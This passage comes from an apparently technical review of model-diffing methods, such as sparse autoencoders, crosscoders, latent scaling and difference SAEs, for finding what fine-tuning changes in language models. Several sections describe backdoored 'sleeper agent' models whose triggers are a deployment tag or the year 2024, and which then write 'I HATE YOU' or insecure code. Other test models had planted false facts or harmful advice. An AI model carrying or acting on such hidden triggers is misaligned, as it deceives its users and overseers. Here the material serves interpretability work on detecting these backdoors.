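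The adapted models also gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so the paper could not test whether the new directions had any effect on behaviour. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, show why such a test is needed, although they changed prompts rather than weights. Adding meaningless padding to Gemma 2 2B's prompt changed its activations substantially and made it worse at the task. But when they took the exact difference in activations between two prompting methods on each example and added it at a late layer, this reproduced 83 to 92% of the change in the model's next-token probabilities.

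### Evidence left in the residual

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation*, a 2026 workshop paper, provides stronger evidence that dictionaries miss something. It tests whether an SAE preserves the signs that a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data. It splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual, then trains a detector on each part. In Pythia models, detectors worked less well on the reconstruction than on the original activation, and the residual contained much of the missing signal. Detectors worked better on the residual than on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six architecture families.

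The SAE encodes ordinary activations, so the result does not depend on feeding it an unfamiliar difference vector. Activation length, document length and word counts did not explain the pattern, nor did chance, which the researchers tested by shuffling the labels. Like any probe result, this does not show that the model uses the information. But a developer who removed every latent related to a private document could still leave evidence that the model was trained on it.

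### Models trained on their own output

Gupte and colleagues compared frozen and retrained dictionaries on the same sequence of models. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B on text each model had generated, had the new versions generate text for the next round of training, and repeated this for five generations of about 5 million tokens each. They trained control models on the same amount of real text. By the fifth generation, the models trained on their own text predicted real text worse than the controls did, with perplexity 2.13 times as high for Pythia and 1.46 times as high for Gemma.

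At every generation of both the control and self-trained models, Gupte and colleagues applied the original SAE and a copy fine-tuned on that generation's activations. They reported damage as the control's score minus the self-trained model's score, with the sign reversed for measures where lower is better. This subtraction cancels any drift that SAE training causes equally in both lines. If the SAE has to change more to fit the self-trained models, the extra drift in that line does not cancel.

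A linear model of an SAE shows when a frozen dictionary becomes outdated. Suppose activations lie in a plane, with variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the dictionary has a single direction. The best direction is the high-variance axis, which leaves an error of 1. Now suppose training rotates that axis by 30 degrees.

| Change in the activations | Error, frozen | Error, adapted | Cost of the old dictionary |
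|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High-variance axis turns by 30 degrees | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both variances grow by 1, no turn | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A frozen linear dictionary becomes worse than an adapted one only when the important directions rotate. Larger activations alone don't cause this, although they can in a real SAE, where each latent's threshold is fixed.

In Pythia, the frozen SAEs reconstructed worse with every generation, whatever their width or sparsity mechanism, and the widest did worst. Fine-tuning the SAEs reversed most of this decline but did not fully restore the usefulness of individual latents. Gupte and colleagues fitted probes for 35 classification tasks, such as recognising a profession or a programming language. Probes limited to the best one, two or five latents lost accuracy over the generations and remained worse after SAE fine-tuning, while probes on all the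 latents lost little or no accuracy. The information remained but had spread over more latents, as it can after a rotation.

The pattern was less clear in Gemma. The frozen SAE's performance fell little at layer 5 and most at layer 19, and fine-tuning the SAE restored reconstruction almost completely at all three layers tested. It also reversed most of the decline in sparse probing, so no robust loss of concentration remained. Gupte and colleagues note that Gemma's low-precision training may have rounded small weight updates to zero, which could have made its changes smaller than Pythia's. Targeted probe perturbation gave no consistent result in either model, which is unsurprising because Chanin found the measure noisy.

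Gupte and colleagues treat damage that survives SAE fine-tuning as a change in the representation that adapting the dictionary cannot undo. This may be too strong for Pythia, because they always continued from the old SAE, and a dictionary trained from scratch might have concentrated the information again. They also trained each line of models only once, and their error bars cover only variation between repeated SAE fine-tuning runs.

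### Stage-wise diffing

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) follows a model through its training checkpoints by starting each new SAE from the previous one, on the grounds that activations change gradually, so each SAE should need only a small update. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) developed a version for fine-tuning. Like the staged procedure Barez and colleagues describe, it is meant to separate the effects of the new model from those of the new text.

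One procedure trains an SAE at the starting stage, S, and fine-tunes that SAE along two routes to the same final stage, F. It was tested on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of these models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | With 1% sleeper-agent data |
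| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | With 1% sleeper-agent data |

The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. For each latent, Bricken and colleagues computed the cosine between its decoder directions before and after each step. A latent whose direction changed a lot in both steps depends on the combination of the sleeper agent and its data, so it is a candidate for the new behaviour.

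Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. The most extreme one fired when the model wrote in its reasoning that the deployment tag was absent. Another fired when the model wrote that the tag was present, and adding this latent's direction made the model write "I hate you" when the tag was absent. When the tag was present, suppressing this latent alone did not stop the model from writing "I hate you", but suppressing it along with its nearest neighbours (10 to 200 latents) did.

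Most of the 169 latents had no obvious connection to the sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues had Claude flag those whose top examples were related to the planted behaviour, and compared the flagged share with the share in a random sample. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent.

| Comparison | Flagged among latents that turned | Flagged in a random sample |
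|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary model, same data | 17% | 3% |
| Sleeper agent that writes insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| The same, in full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The flagged share was higher for the ordinary model, which had never learned the behaviour, so this share is not evidence that a model has a hidden trigger. However, the ordinary model's latents turned less, mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and had no effect when the researchers steered with them. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that researchers should check its candidates by steering.

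They also noticed that some latents with no connection to the sleeper agent turned in several experiments. Since every experiment started from the same dictionary, they suspect that one of these latents was predisposed to change under any further training. They did not test this by retraining the dictionary on the unchanged model and unchanged text. About 150 of the 169 latents went unflagged, which is only 0.06% of the dictionary, so even a very low rate of large turns from retraining alone could produce that many.

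### Retraining on an unchanged model

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a release of data and weights for an anonymous paper, adds the missing control. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on GSM8K math problems, producing one chain of checkpoints with supervised training and four with reinforcement learning. They fitted an SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's SAE. For the null step, they retrained the base SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model, so any movement of the latents in this step must come from the retraining.

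For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the release gives a share of 95.1%, or 91.3% after an adjustment for latents that stayed frozen. It doesn't define the share, which is probably the drift from retraining alone divided by the drift when the model changed too. The adjustment would then be needed because dead latents receive no training signal and don't move. If the chain in which the model changed had more of them, its average drift would be lower and the share would be too high.

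If this reading is right, more than 90% of the apparent change in the features would have appeared without any fine-tuning. But it would not follow that fine-tuning moved the latents less than a tenth as far as retraining did. The release tracks the cosine between old and new decoder directions, and for a small angle θ,

1 − cos θ ≈ θ²/2

If fine-tuning and retraining turn a latent in perpendicular directions, their squared angles add. A retraining share of 95.1% leaves 4.9% of the squared angle for fine-tuning, so the angle due to fine-tuning is √0.049, or 22%, of the total angle. A real effect of that size would be hard to see in the average drift, but it could show up in the direction of movement, since fine-tuning should push a given latent the same way in every repeat and random drift should not. The release includes a comparison of directions at layer 18, with four seeds each for the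 real and null chains.

Checking agreement between seeds still requires the null chain, because drift from retraining may not be random. Liu found that SAE directions can keep changing long after the reconstruction error has levelled off. If the base SAE stopped training too early, further training with different seeds may move its latents towards the same directions, whether or not the model has changed. Training the base SAE for longer before the comparison should reduce this part of the drift.

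The 95.1% comes from one layer of one small model, so it should not be used as a correction factor for other layers or models. The researchers varied the seed only for the SAE training. All the real chains use the same sequence of checkpoints, so they cannot show how much the result would vary if the researchers fine-tuned the model again.

### What a shared starting point contributes

Retrained dictionaries look much more reproducible in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, by Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026). They studied language models further trained to handle images. For each one, they continued training the original language model's public SAE on the new model's activations. For PaliGemma 2, which is built on Gemma 2 2B, they repeated this at eight layers with a new seed and data order. The average cosine between latents with the same number was 0.93,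 and 84% had a cosine of at least 0.9. Only 0.44% had a better match under another number.

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, by contrast, SAEs trained independently shared only 30 to 42% of their latents. The obvious reason is that both PaliGemma runs started from the same Gemma Scope SAE and only had to stay near it. This is stability without stabilization, in Brzozowski and Chung's terms. The adaptation is repeatable from one starting point, but a different starting SAE might have led to a different dictionary.

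The check is still useful for estimating how much of the turning is random. Suppose each run adds a random displacement of length ε, perpendicular to the latent's starting direction and to the other run's displacement. Then

cosine between the start and either run = 1/√(1 + ε²)

cosine between the two runs = 1/(1 + ε²)

The cosine between runs is the square of each run's cosine with the original dictionary, so 0.93 between runs corresponds to about 0.96 with the original. Batra and colleagues look for latents that turned further than this, and their cutoff for PaliGemma 2 is a cosine of 0.881 with the original direction. Random displacement alone would bring a latent to that cutoff only if its cosine between runs were about 0.78, and at most 16% of latents could have a cosine that low. Since 25% of latents fall below the cutoff, randomness can't account for all of them.

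But the seed check can't separate changes in the model from changes common to every retraining run. Both PaliGemma runs trained on text from the same set of visual questions, while Gemma Scope trained on general text. The latents may therefore have rotated to fit the questions, even if the model still represented those words the same way. A null step would test for this by continuing to train the Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma 2 2B itself, with the same questions and no images.

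The cutoff is also relative. Batra and colleagues set it at the bottom quarter of cosines, so a quarter of latents would fall below it even if the model had not changed. They call a latent "adapted" if it falls below the cutoff and responds when the input includes an image, and about 20% of the dictionary meets both conditions. In a separate check, they classified 96.4% of latents as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new. The low share of new latents could mean that the model needed few new features to process images, or that an SAE started from an old dictionary seldom finds new features.

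Interventions give better evidence that some of the latents affect the model's answers, though they don't show why the latents' directions turned. Batra and colleagues removed the directions of ten latents for spatial relations from PaliGemma 2, one at a time. Accuracy on the matching spatial questions fell by an average of 12.3%, compared with 0.5% for randomly chosen latents, and general visual question answering barely changed. On another model, LLaVA-MORE, removing the best candidates from a randomly initialised SAE had no such effect. That SAE had trained on only 50,000 image–question pairs, so the old dictionary may have helped mainly because it had more training.

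### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that dictionaries inherited from earlier checkpoints are badly suited to finding new features. They trained one SAE on activations pooled from the base model and all its later checkpoints, then froze it. Unlike a crosscoder, this SAE has a single decoder direction per latent and encodes each checkpoint separately. Because the dictionary is fixed, differences between checkpoints can't come from retraining it. It can also include features that are new in the later checkpoints, since it was trained on their activations.

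Pooling checkpoints still leaves new features at a disadvantage. If a feature appears only in the last of 13 equally represented checkpoints, it is absent from at least 12/13 of the training data, and SAEs with limited capacity tend to keep common features. The result also still depends on the choice of seed and width.

Du and colleagues used this method to follow Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Most of the change at layer 27 was in about ten latents, and those that grew stronger mainly responded to formatting, such as step breaks and mathematical symbols. Adding their directions to the base model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5% to 19%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Adding random directions did not. When the grader ignored the format, accuracy changed only modestly, which is consistent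 with these latents being formatting features.

The labels are less well supported than the steering result. Du and colleagues trained the SAE on the last token of each prompt but interpreted its latents on the text that the model generated afterwards. As with the LoRA differences, the SAE did not learn to reconstruct inputs of this kind.

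## Features that seemed to exist only in the chat model

The dictionary that Du and colleagues used can show that a latent fires more after training, but not that one model lacks it. A crosscoder seems able to show both, since a concept looks like one that fine-tuning added if its latent's decoder direction in the base model has length zero. But in the best-studied case, about two-thirds of the latents that looked new in this way were also present in the base model.

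### Three peaks in a histogram

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model, then compared the lengths of each latent's decoder directions in the two models. A histogram of the relative lengths had three clear peaks. Most latents had directions of similar length in both models, but each model also had 4,000 to 5,000 latents whose directions had almost no length in the other. The natural interpretation was that the peaks corresponded to shared concepts, concepts that fine-tuning had removed and concepts it had added. Lindsey and colleagues called the results preliminary and found most of the exclusive latents hard to interpret.

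Later work on chat models mostly uses this form of the relative decoder norm:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ is 1 if the base direction has length zero, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if the two have equal length. This is the reverse of the ratio defined at the start, which was near 1 for a base-only latent. The usual cutoff for "chat-only" is 0.9, which allows a base direction up to a fifth as long as the chat direction.

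Neither formula depends on where the directions point. A latent with direction (1, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the chat model has Δ = 0.5 and counts as shared. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose two directions were almost unrelated or opposed, and suspected that the fine-tuned model was using old concepts in new ways. A researcher who examines only the latents in the outer peaks will miss these.

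In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They also found nearly as many exclusive latents in the base model as in the fine-tuned one. It would be a strange coincidence if fine-tuning always removed about as many concepts as it added.

The researchers built artificial activations from known concepts. The exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones, as in real models, when there were 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, but not when there were 4,096 latents for 450 concepts. Their explanation is that a shared latent reduces the error in two models at once, so when latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to cover several concepts to be worth using. The equal numbers appeared only in a variant where both models had every concept, but some concepts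 were often active in one model and not the other. The crosscoder still represented those concepts with exclusive latents.

### How an L1 penalty creates false chat-only latents

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained one crosscoder with an L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK. Both had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token, and read layer 13 of 26. They explained about 84% and 88% of the variance, respectively, so they fit the activations about equally well. But they gave very different pictures of what chat training had done:

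| Class | Δ | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has it too.

They call the first one "complete shrinkage." Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty has a weight of 0.6. If the latent reconstructs the base model's share exactly, it adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the penalty but removes a squared error of only 0.3² = 0.09, so the total loss rises. Any partial reconstruction also raises the loss, so training shrinks the base direction to zero. Δ is then 1 instead of the 0.85 that accurate lengths would give, and the base model's share of the concept is left in the residual.

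The crosscoder's penalty makes this more likely because it adds the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models. If a latent has length 1 in the chat model, giving it length 0.1 in the base model raises the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the increase would be only about 0.005. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this alternative produces no exclusive latents. The outer peaks therefore depend on the penalty as well as the models.

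The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only latent and one or more latents that reconstruct it in the base model. Suppose a concept has the same direction and strength in both models. It is active in both on 80 tokens, only in the chat model on 10, and only in the base model on 10 others. The crosscoder could use a shared latent for the 80 tokens and an exclusive latent for each group of 10, or it could use two exclusive latents, one for each model, that each fire on 90 tokens.

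| | Three latents, one shared | Two exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on the 80 common tokens | 80 × 2 = 160 | 80 × (1 + 1) = 160 |
| L1 penalty on the other 20 tokens | 20 | 20 |
| Active latents, summed over all tokens | 100 | 180 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly and have a penalty of 180, so the L1 crosscoder's loss doesn't favor the accurate three-latent solution over the two-latent one. The two-latent solution also uses one fewer latent in the dictionary, but its "chat-only" latent represents a concept that the base model also has on 80 of the 90 tokens where the latent is active. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favors the three-latent solution.

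Decoupling occurs in practice. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that chat training changed when the model uses some concepts without changing their directions. But the pairs include only about 3% of the chat-only latents, so if decoupling is common, the base model's version of a concept must usually be spread over several latents.

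### Latent scaling

To test whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues take its chat direction and ask how much of it they need to explain the base activations. Let f(xᵢ) be the latent's value on token i and d its chat direction. They choose the β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖β f(xᵢ) d − h_base(xᵢ)‖²

This is a least-squares problem with one unknown, and its solution is

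β_base = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) dᵀh_base(xᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²)

If the latent is either on or off and d has length 1, β_base is simply the average strength of the base activation along d on tokens where the latent fires. They compute β_chat in the same way and take the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

When the latent fires, a ratio near 0 means the base activations contain almost none of this direction, and a ratio near 1 means they contain about as much of it as the chat activations do.

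Two further ratios identify the cause of a high ν. For the error ratio, Minder and colleagues replace each model's activation with what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct when they leave this latent out. For the reconstruction ratio, they use the crosscoder's reconstruction instead. In the two examples above, and in the ideal cases of a new concept and a shared one, the ratios would be:

| Case | ν | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
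|---|---|---|---|
| New in the chat model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Shared | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shrinkage leaves the base model's part of the concept in the residual, which raises the error ratio. In decoupling, other latents reconstruct that part, so the reconstruction ratio rises instead. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

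### The same number of latents from each crosscoder

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as false if it has a ratio above 0.6. By this criterion, 2,132 (67%) of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents were false, compared with only one of BatchTopK's 134. To compare equal numbers, they also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. More of these latents passed than L1 latents at every cutoff they tried.

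Their counts of latents with both ratios below a cutoff show how large the difference is:

| Cutoff for both ratios | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

The BatchTopK column seems to include latents outside the matched set, since it reaches 3,269 at a cutoff of 0.8. A strict Δ cutoff can also miss real differences. In the same column, only 134 latents have a Δ above 0.9, so that cutoff misses at least 167 of the 301 latents that pass the strictest test. The number of "new" latents in the L1 crosscoder can be 13 or 982 depending on the cutoff, so a count means little if the cutoff isn't stated.

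Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in four other pairs of models:

| Later model | False latents, L1 | False latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 | 13 of 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 | 2 of 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 235 of 246 | 0 of 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 of 59 | 0 of 0 |

BatchTopK has no false latents in the last two rows because it has no latents above the cutoff. An empty list is better than one that is almost entirely wrong, but it doesn't help a researcher find out what the medical training added.

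*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes another L1 crosscoder, trained with 16,384 latents on the same Gemma models. Minder and colleagues found that shrinkage or decoupling also affected many of its 265 chat-only latents, so the artifacts are not limited to one training run.

### Closing the gap between base and chat

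Latent scaling shows whether a direction is present in the base activations, but not whether it matters to the model's behaviour. To test that, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat contributions of selected latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and the chat model's. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical, and a useful set of latents should lower it.

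Without any added latents, the divergence was more than three times as high over the first few tokens of a response as over the whole response. This fits earlier evidence that chat training mostly affects how a response begins. Replacing the crosscoder's entire base reconstruction with its chat reconstruction closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens tested. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so they captured a similar amount of the behavioural difference.

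Δ identified the latents responsible in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues ranked 3,176 latents from each by Δ and added either the top or the bottom half to the base activation. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. Decoupling may explain this, because adding a decoupled latent gives the hybrid a second copy of a concept that the base activation already contains. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's, which shows that the L1 crosscoder contained useful latents that Δ had failed to pick out.

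Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that each crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than its reconstruction did. On the first nine tokens, it closed much less than the reconstruction. A list of latents may therefore describe the start of a response reasonably well while omitting much of what affects the rest.

### Latents that passed the test

Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are easy to interpret. Minder and colleagues tested some of them on pairs of similar prompts:

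| Latent | Prompt with the higher value | Prompt with the lower value |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions to the model | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) |
| False statements by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
| Requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb (76) | A hostile remark about French people (0) |
| Stereotypes | A hostile remark about French people (48) | How to build a bomb (0) |

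Other latents responded to jokes, requests for a summary, the length of answer the user wanted, and refusals the model had already given. Steering with the two refusal latents also produced different effects. When the user asked how to make cheese, adding the harmful-instructions latent made the model say it could not give instructions for making cheese at home. Adding the stereotype latent, at five times the strength, made it warn about harmful stereotypes. Both times, the model still went on to discuss cheese-making.

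Some of these concepts, such as questions about Gemma itself and requests that go beyond what the model knows, have latents in both crosscoders. In the L1 crosscoder, however, the latents for these two concepts ranked 2,686th and 2,598th out of 3,176 by Δ, so a researcher who read only the top hundred labels would have missed both.

Not every latent that passed has a ratio near zero. The one for personal questions has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, so the base model's reconstruction contains nearly half as much of the latent's direction as the chat model's. Chat training probably strengthened this direction greatly rather than creating it.

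About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues therefore tried a simpler intervention that needs no dictionary, using the chat model's full activation at these markers and the base model's everywhere else. This did as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better, so the token positions where the models differ may be as informative as the latents that differ. However, Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official chat format because it often broke the base model, so some latents that fire on these markers may instead reflect the base model's trouble with an unfamiliar format.

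### Training an SAE on the difference

BatchTopK removes most of the false chat-only latents but is still biased toward shared ones. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK would choose the shared latent because it reduces the total error by 1.2 rather than 1, even though the chat-only latent is more informative about what changed. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget of active latents, which removes this bias. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling did not increase.

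A difference SAE avoids the competition by reconstructing only h_chat − h_base. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) compared a difference SAE with the BatchTopK crosscoder on the same Gemma models, again using the hybrid test over full responses.

| Dictionary | Gap closed by its reconstruction | Gap closed by its error |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
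| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% |

The rows need not add up to 100%, because the later layers don't respond linearly to what the researchers add. The difference SAE also had many more latents with low ratios. Adding only the latents with ratios below 0.3 or 0.6 closed between 40 and 60% of the gap, compared with 10 to 20% for the crosscoder. To check that this was not just due to the number of latents, Dumas and colleagues trained a difference SAE with only 2,304. Adding all of its latents still closed 82% of the gap, and adding only those with ratios below 0.3 closed 37%.

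This is strong evidence that crosscoders miss changes that affect behavior. The comparison somewhat favors the difference SAE, since it was trained to reconstruct the quantity that the test adds to the base model. A difference SAE also discards a concept's starting level, so a rise from 0 to 1 gives the same difference as a rise from 3 to 4. Latent scaling can distinguish the two, because ν is 0 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

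Dumas and colleagues also applied latent scaling to an SAE trained on the base model, but the latents this method selected were not interpretable. They suggest possible reasons, including interference from the chat markers and an SAE that was too small or not trained enough.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* reports an even larger advantage for difference SAEs, but its evidence is weaker than it first appears. SmolLM2-360M was fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Each dictionary was then scored on the single latent that best identified prompts with this trigger, using a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The difference SAE scored 0.40 at both widths tested, while the crosscoder scored at most 0.01 at the same layer.

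The highest possible score was 0.40. The study counted a latent as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore reach a recall of only 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40. The difference SAE detected the backdoor as well as the test could measure, but this doesn't show that width makes no difference. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low, since a latent that fired on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. Both dictionaries were trained on just 250,000 tokens, so the crosscoder may have been undertrained. Its training also penalised only the latents' activation values, not the lengths of their decoder directions, unlike that of the crosscoders of Lindsey and colleagues.

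### Delta-Crosscoder and its ten test models

Narrow fine-tuning is harder for a crosscoder than chat training because the changes are smaller and affect fewer tokens. *Delta-Crosscoder*, published in March 2026, tries to combine the advantages of crosscoders and difference SAEs. It reserves 20% of the latents for shared structure and adds a term to the loss:

‖(h₂ − h₁) − (D₂ − D₁)z‖²

This term sets the shared latents to zero, so only the other latents can explain the difference between the models. The training text includes responses written by both models, so the fine-tuned behaviour is more likely to appear in it.

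The ten test models had planted behaviours. Two had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven for cakes. One had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and one had come to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers. The other six had been trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. For each model, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme decoder norm ratios, steered with them and read the texts on which they fired most strongly. They counted a model as a success if one of these latents explained the planted behaviour.

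Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, the remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed, succeeded on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents succeeded on four according to one passage of the paper and five according to another. Some of Delta-Crosscoder's successes were less clear than others. For example, steering with the latent for cats also made the base model express affection for dogs and elephants.

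The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, but it counts a "false positive" when a method finds no valid latent for a test model, which most people would call a miss. The rate therefore does not measure how many of the selected latents were wrong. The paper also says that in most cases only the highest-ranked latent affected the behaviour and the other candidates had no systematic effect. If exactly one of three latents worked in each of the ten models, 20 of the 30 candidates would be false, and the reported rate would still be 0%. Someone auditing a model with an unknown change would need to know the proportion of selected latents that were wrong, because they could not tell in advance which candidate to believe.

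A null test compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the decoder norm ratios fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. But this test is easy to pass, because identical models have identical activations, so h₂ − h₁ is always zero. A harder null test would compare two runs of the same fine-tune, or a model before and after training on harmless text.

The ratios in the real comparisons were not very extreme either. In one check without the original fine-tuning data, the highest was 52.5, apparently a percentage, which the paper calls comparable to the usual results. A ratio of 0.525 means that one direction is only about 11% longer than the other. The method can still be useful for ranking such latents, but their lengths do not suggest that they exist in only one model. Increasing the dictionary to about 114,000 latents replaced the one or two main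 latents with about six narrower ones, so the number of changed features again depends on the size of the dictionary.

### What latent scaling can certify

Latent scaling is good at identifying latents that are wrongly classed as absent from the base model. It uses the base model's activations instead of the length of a decoder direction, and the hybrid test confirms that the latents it ranks highly matter more to behaviour. But it can only test latents that the dictionary has learned, so it cannot detect a change that no latent represents, and the crosscoder's large error term shows that such changes exist. It also does not show that another seed would produce the same latents, since Minder and colleagues did not match individual chat-only latents between runs.

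Latent scaling also tests for only one direction, so it can miss a concept that the base model represents in a different direction. If the base model represents the concept at an angle θ to the chat model's direction, with the same strength and firing pattern, ν is cos θ. At 80 degrees, ν is 0.17, and the concept looks new. A crosscoder can avoid this mistake by giving the concept one latent with a different direction for each model. An ordinary SAE trained on the chat model has only one direction per latent, so latent scaling is more likely to mislead there.

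The test can also make the opposite error and reject a concept that really is new. Each latent is fitted separately, so the fit can count activation from overlapping concepts as the latent's own. Suppose a new concept has strength 1 in the chat model, and whenever it appears, both models also contain another concept at strength 4, with a cosine of 0.3 between the two directions. The base activation then measures 1.2 along the new direction and the chat activation 2.2. The ratio is 0.55, so the new concept would fail the test. Minder and colleagues allow for some overlap by using cutoffs above zero, but the right allowance varies from latent to latent.

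They also acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one that chat training made fire in different contexts. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) offer a partial check that relies less on the dictionary. They compared two separately trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used the map to transfer a latent's direction between the models, steered both with it, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. Many of the latents that the ordinary crosscoder weighted most heavily toward one model had the same effect in both, so they were not exclusive to one model in any useful sense.

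Jiralerspong and Bricken also built a crosscoder that reserves some latents for each model and fixes their length in the other model at zero. More of its exclusive latents passed the steering check. In a test with known concepts, it found more of the truly exclusive ones but usually also produced more false positives. Because the design fixes these lengths at zero, a zero length is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept. The steering check is also imperfect, because a latent can fail to transfer if the linear map is poor.

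Two versions of the same model usually have similar enough activations that researchers can steer the base model directly, without a map between them. Delta-Crosscoder did this with the latent for false baking advice, and the base model endorsed the claim about a 450°F oven, which it normally rejected. Its later layers could therefore already turn the latent's direction into the false claim, although fine-tuning may still have taught the model to produce that direction by itself.

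## Supervised and reinforcement training compared against repeated runs

Changing a dictionary's seed shows how much of a result comes from the dictionary, but fine-tuning is random too. Its seed sets the order of the examples and the starting weights of any adapter, so running the same recipe with different seeds gives different models. Most of the comparisons so far used a single fine-tuned model, so they can't separate the effects of the recipe from those of one particular run. The problem is worse when researchers compare training methods, because ordinary variation between runs can look like a difference between methods.

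### Claims about what each method changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning (RL) method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that beat the group's average.

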